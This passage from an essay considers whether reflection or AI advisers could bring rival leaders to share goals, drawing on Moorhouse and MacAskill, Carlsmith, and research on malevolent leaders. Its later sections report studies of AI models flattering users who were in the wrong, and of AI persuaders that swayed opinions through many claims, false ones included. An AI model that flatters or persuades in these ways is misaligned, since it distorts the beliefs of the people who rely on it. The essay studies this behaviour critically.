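If there were moral facts for people to discover, that would help explain why reflection might strongly tend to lead them to the same goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such facts would make agreement more likely, but might not make people act on it. The true morality could be very strange by present standards and demand a great deal. If moral beliefs automatically motivate people, they may avoid learning what morality demands, as some avoid conversations about how much they should give to charity. If they don't, people may accept the truth and carry on as before, as many ethics professors apparently do when they believe eating meat is wrong but still eat it.

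Suppose instead that there are no such facts, and that what is good for each person is what she would want after reflecting in the way she thinks best. The gap between believing and acting is then smaller, because her conclusions come from her own desires. But nothing makes different people's conclusions converge. People start with different intuitions, and they differ over how much to trust them, which arguments to find persuasive and how far to let reflection change their views. Even two people who both became utilitarians and wanted to fill the world with happiness could disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them.

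Many people expect reflection to lead humans, but not aliens or machines, to the same goals, because humans share a nature. Those who are optimistic about a ruler with an obedient superintelligence expect something like this of people with ordinary goodwill. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either convergence among all thinking beings or no convergence even among humans. They think human nature is too loose a constraint to settle such fine questions, and that anything strong enough to settle them, such as a decisive argument, would probably work on other thinking beings too.

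Their conclusion depends on how much agreement they are looking for. They ask whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could, and they assume only a narrow range of futures would qualify, so even small disagreements could lose much of that value. Leaders who need to avoid a war can disagree about nearly everything else. But a general agreement that war is bad may not be enough. All three leaders in the technology race ranked catastrophe last and still acted differently.

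### Disagreement about facts

Another reply is that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people who argue about euthanasia may both want to protect the vulnerable and disagree only about what legalizing it would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many disputes are like this, and that advanced AI could settle a large number of them. This also fits the evidence from Deliberative Polls, where shifts of opinion followed the clearest pattern on questions of fact.

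Settling the facts can also reveal disagreements that nobody had noticed. Suppose two allied governments both oppose a new weapon, one because it thinks the weapon is unreliable and the other because it thinks the weapon is cruel. A test that proved the weapon reliable would end their agreement. Nobody knows how much moral disagreement would remain if people agreed on all the facts, because that has never happened. Shinger and Shcanlon suggest that at least some would.

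### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in moral trade, in which people with different values each give up what matters less to them. Someone who hates littering might start recycling if a neighbour who cares about recycling stops dropping litter. Both then think the world has improved, although neither has changed their mind.

The gains could be very large. For example, suppose two groups have to divide 100 galaxies. The first wants a good life for people roughly as they are now, and places 90% of the value in our galaxy. The second wants as much happiness as possible and values all the galaxies equally. If they split every galaxy in half, each gets 50% of what it wants. If the first takes our galaxy and the second takes the other 99, the first gets 90% of what it wants and the second gets 99%.

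Groups with similar values may have less to trade with each other. Two religions that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and either would find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist. Trade also requires that someone with power holds the view in question. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views that may be held by only one person in a million. If everyone had some influence, thousands of people could bargain for such a view. If ten leaders decided everything and were as likely as anyone else to hold it, the chance that at least one did would be about 1 in 100,000.

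Moorhouse and MacAskill are only mildly encouraged by the thought that abundance would make the powerful more generous. They estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes without spending the principal, and that they give away about $50 billion.

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he pays her. Either way, he is worse off than if she had never existed. The more he cares, the more she can extort, so if reflection made one leader kinder but left rival leaders unchanged, it could make the kinder leader easier to exploit. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if people carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of what trade achieves.

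In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse lists some hopeful positions that he considers weakened but "not totally doomed". One is held by people who would be content if their own part of the world went well and nothing repugnant happened elsewhere. Such people are easy to trade with because they ask for little. A reader in the thread argues that humanity will probably miss the best possible future anyway and should focus on moving reliably towards better ones.

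For leaders, that would mean looking for terms that both sides prefer to a fight. Such terms often exist when one government mainly wants security and the other mainly wants wealth. They are much harder to find when both want to be first, because only one can be.

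## Whether decision-makers would let an AI adviser question their goals

Two governments that both want to be first could agree more easily if one of them came to want something else. An AI adviser might help a leader reconsider that goal, but only if she let it ask why she wants to win, and she could just as easily tell it to work out how to win.

### What leaders want advice about

In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook. The politicians then ask how to put that outlook into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Japan's cabinet treated its war study the same way in 1941. Anyone who can write an AI system's instructions can likewise limit it to advising on how to achieve their goals.

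Leaders have some legitimate reasons not to let an AI adviser question their goals. Voters chose a minister partly for her goals, and they may reasonably feel cheated if she drops them after private conversations with a machine. An adviser that questions a policy's purpose every week also makes the policy hard to carry out. But neither reason rules out her asking once whether the goal is right, before she makes a decision she can't reverse.

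Whether a decision-maker would want an AI adviser to question her goals may depend on how she holds them. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two ways in which a woman called Alice might want to do good. She might want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but carry on even if she learned that something else was better. Or she might want to do whatever is best, and help the poor only because she thinks that is best. In the second case she has reason to look for an adviser who will tell her if she is wrong, whereas in the first she would rather have one who knows which charities work.

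Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people today are much interested in finding out what is best, whatever it turns out to be. People like various things, including their own power, and want more of them. If they were offered the conclusions of a version of themselves that had reflected for far longer, many would call the idea senseless, assume that their views would not have changed, or find that version unpleasantly alien.

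A man buying his partner a birthday present may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he could no longer justify favouring her over a stranger, and would spend the money differently. He will probably buy the present anyway. Hearing his reflective self's reasons might not change his mind, because an argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

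They suspect all this but don't cite a survey, and the present is an extreme case because few people want to stop loving their partners. Many more might agree to ask whether they care too much about rank. Researchers could measure this by asking people to name a goal and offering them an hour with an AI system that would either help with the goal or question it. If most people chose help, the researchers could find out how much money it would take for them to accept the questions. People who are sure of their goals would probably want more money than people who are unsure, because the argument for goal preservation gives them a reason to refuse and they have less to gain from the questions.

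### Why a wiser self may lack authority

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that no idealised version of a person can settle what the actual person should want. People who hope that reflection will improve leaders often assume the opposite, that a leader who was better informed and had thought for longer would be right about what to want. Some philosophers build a theory of value on this idea, holding that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of her would value it. Carlsmith had previously treated this theory as roughly his best guess.

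Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information, which he thinks would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, an enormous pattern of light bouncing between tiny machines. It says the pattern is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and admits that it can't explain the appeal to him. Carlsmith is tempted to create a world of happy puppies instead, but the being tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. He would agree if he became that being, but he can't tell now whether it has found something precious or its values have gone wrong.

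People don't keep their goals in a separate part of the mind, as a machine might in its program, so nobody can simply give them more knowledge and check that their goals stayed the same. A process for working out what a person would want if she were better informed has to turn a mix of beliefs, habits and wants into a consistent set of goals. Different processes may produce different goals, so someone has to choose one. If the person chooses by her present preferences, she may choose badly. For example, a woman with little interest in the truth might pick a process that keeps her ignorant. Letting her idealised self choose is circular, because that self depends on which process is used. Nor does the idealised self's approval show that the process was a good one, since a person brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing.

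Carlsmith's possible wiser selves might disagree about a great deal and still nearly all agree that he shouldn't torture cats, so he doesn't conclude that every choice is as good as any other. He also trusts some of these selves more than others. One that he trusts more is a ghost that can go anywhere and see other people's lives up close, but is not much cleverer than he is. If it told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. His trust fades as he imagines the ghost turning into something he can't understand. He treats all these selves as candidate advisers and says that the choice of which to follow is his own.

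If he is right, a leader isn't necessarily irrational when she ignores an adviser's account of what she would want after centuries of thought. She might listen to an adviser that behaved more like the ghost. It could show her what a missile strike would do to the people on one street, for instance, and let her decide how much that matters to her.

### Leaders with malevolent traits

Some people would not react to that street as the adviser hoped. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) quotes Albert Speer's claim that Hitler loved the film of the executions of men who had plotted to kill him, and had it shown over and over. The essay is about people who score very high on at least some of four overlapping traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others, with little concern for morality), narcissism, psychopathy (boldness, callousness and a lack of guilt)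 and sadism.

Althaus and Baumann suggest several reasons why such people often gain power. Many of them are obsessed with power and fame, and traits such as Machiavellianism may help them win power. In a country without the rule of law, anyone unwilling to murder and betray is at a considerable disadvantage. Rivals may also mistakenly trust them, as Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long. Winston Churchill recognised that mistake but thought he could trust Stalin. But power can also make people worse, so some of the traits that biographers find in dictators may result from ruling.

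The evidence about dictators is weak, as Althaus and Baumann acknowledge. Nobody can give dead dictators a personality test, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm and overlook it in those who did good. Althaus and Baumann are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make wars and arms races more likely, and they think that extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than leaders' personalities.

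Research on leaders in general finds a smaller effect than the famous examples suggest. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined the results of 92 studies and, according to Medical Xpress (2018), found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders, but found no evidence that executive suites are full of psychopaths. But in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers wrote that organisations are failing to screen out such people, at least when choosing male leaders. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another meta-analysis, found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were neither better nor worse at leading. Their extraversion could explain their rise, as the people who promote them may simply like someone outgoing.

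A weak link can still matter when a few people hold great power. If a fraction $q$ of leaders have highly malevolent traits, and each leader's traits are independent of the others', the chance that at least one of $n$ leaders has them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of people have such traits and are twice as likely as others to become leaders, so that $q$ is about 2%. Among ten leaders who control powerful AI, the chance that at least one has such traits is about 18%, compared with about 10% if leaders were typical of the population.

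An adviser would probably not cure such a leader. These traits seem fairly stable over a person's life, and Althaus and Baumann say there is no established treatment for them. The attempts they cite give little reason for optimism, although those attempts involved human therapists, not years of daily conversation with an AI system.

An AI adviser could still help a leader with his plans if he wouldn't let it question his goals. People with psychopathic traits take extreme risks, and malevolent people in general are probably more willing to make threats, so an accurate account of how a threat might ruin them could restrain them even if they cared about nobody else. Althaus and Baumann also think that many of the world's biggest problems come mostly from incompetence, irrationality, indifference and failures to coordinate. A leader could accept help with most of these without letting anyone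 question her goals.

### Advisers that flatter

A leader who is not sadistic may still prefer an adviser that tells her she is right. Developers call this behaviour in AI models sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how common it was in 11 leading models. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. In 51% of cases, on average, the models told the writer that he or she was not at fault.

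Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a quarrel, imagined being the person in the wrong, and read either a flattering AI response or one that agreed with the forum. In another, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with either a flattering or a non-flattering model. The table shows how participants with the flattering AI differed from the others.

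| | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

These people may have cared just as much about their friends and relatives as before. The flattering models were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A woman who badly wants to keep a friend won't apologise if she thinks she did nothing wrong. In that case the flattery changed her beliefs about the quarrel but not her goal.

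Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised, and chose quarrels with fairly low stakes. They also compared two kinds of AI with each other, so some of the difference may be because the franker model made people humbler, which would be encouraging for anyone who wants to build an honest adviser. The published version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility.

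However, decision-makers might not keep an honest AI adviser. Participants trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. Developers who train models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering, even if nobody intends it. The participants never asked for flattery; they just thought the flattering answers were better. A leader who tried several advisers and kept the one that impressed her most could make the same mistake, so she could end up with an AI that flatters her without being asked, which the optimist did not expect.

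### Advisers that persuade

AI systems can also weaken people's firmly held beliefs. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then replied to that evidence and tried to change their minds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This gives some reason to hope that an AI adviser could correct a leader's false beliefs about her enemies, although the participants' careers did not depend on what they believed.

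Such conversations can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, according to research cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own four experiments compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated how far they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated it again. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI models moved opinion about 14 points further than a chat unrelated to politics. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed about 8 points, although they had helped to choose the topics and had prepared for hours. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm managed no more than 7 points.

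The AI models' advantage seems to have come from how much they could say. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The kinds of persuader that made more checkable claims per conversation changed opinions more, and the total number of these claims predicted this better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders had told them false things, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

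In the remaining experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These donors may not have acquired a new goal. The AI had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, and someone who already wanted to help children could give more after hearing that. When participants made another decision about donating about four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect of either kind of conversation. If the AI had made people care more about distant children for their own sake, that concern would probably have affected the new decision too. The AI's effect on policy opinions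 also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect became too small to detect. But a leader who talked to her adviser every morning would give it many chances to renew the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite work in which AI changed people's moral stances. This is closer to a change of goals, but a new stance on euthanasia, for example, may reflect only new beliefs about its consequences. Researchers could check by asking participants for their stance before the conversation and again several months later, each time telling them which consequences to assume, as with the question about refugees.

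A leader who invites an AI adviser to question her goals is also trusting the people who trained it, because whoever controls a persuasive model can decide which positions it will argue for. If two rival leaders bought their advisers from the same company, neither would have an advantage, but the company could influence both.

### Telling better reasoning from persuasion

A persuader starts with a conclusion and looks for a way to bring someone to it. An adviser who only wants a leader to reason well doesn't need to know where she will end up. For beliefs, this difference has a mathematical counterpart. If she updates by conditionalising, her present probability for $s$ must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after seeing the evidence:

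$$P(s) = \sum_k P(e_k)\,P(s \mid e_k)$$

A leader who puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and expects a forecast of either 10% or 50% with equal probability, satisfies this equation. Now suppose she knows that her adviser has instructions to raise her estimate to 50% whatever the facts are. She can then learn nothing about the risk from its arguing for 50%, though she may still learn from particular claims she can check. Other people can sometimes predict how her estimate will change even when nobody is manipulating her, as a teacher can predict that a pupil will give up a wrong answer. It is a warning sign if she could have predicted the change herself from the adviser's instructions alone.

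Something similar applies to goals, if reflection is supposed to reveal what a person already values. Many leaders might each think they are equally likely to value the agreement at 60 or at 80. If an adviser only helped them find out which, about half should end up at each value. If nearly all of them ended up at 80, either they had misjudged the odds or the adviser had changed how much they valued the agreement.

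A single leader can use a simpler test by asking whether she still endorses the change in her goal after seeing how the adviser produced it and hearing the best case against it. She would need the adviser's instructions, a list of its claims with the errors marked, and anything relevant that it left out. Another adviser would then argue for her old goal with the same amount of time and number of words. Because a fluent model can overwhelm a reader with the volume of its text, both advisers should write short messages at human speed, though this would also make it harder for an honest adviser to change her mind when she is wrong.

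Someone who gave to Save the Children might pass this test easily. She could learn that the AI had been instructed to get her to donate, check what it told her about the charity, and still be glad she gave. The woman who decided not to apologise to her friend would probably fail it, because if her friend had asked the same model about the quarrel, it would very likely have told him that he was right too.

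The test is less reliable when the change affects the goals she uses to judge it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing falsehoods or obvious logical errors. An altruist who hears about the novel may consider it brainwashing, but if she reads it, she will think it opened her eyes. Whether she endorses the change therefore depends on when she is asked. She could decide beforehand which methods she would accept and choose a friend to check on her afterwards. But a leader who did this might also rule out changes she would later be grateful for, such as coming to care about an enemy's children.

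Another warning sign is that a method would have worked equally well for any conclusion. Carlsmith also considers this but doesn't think it settles the matter. People come to love their families and home towns through a process that would have attached them equally well to others, and few regard that love as a trick. The leader can check whether the adviser was right about a fact, but she may have nothing to check a final goal against except other things she cares about.

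Passing the test also doesn't make a new goal better for other people. A leader who gave up mercy could read all of her conversations, hear the best case for mercy from a second adviser, and still be glad she gave it up.
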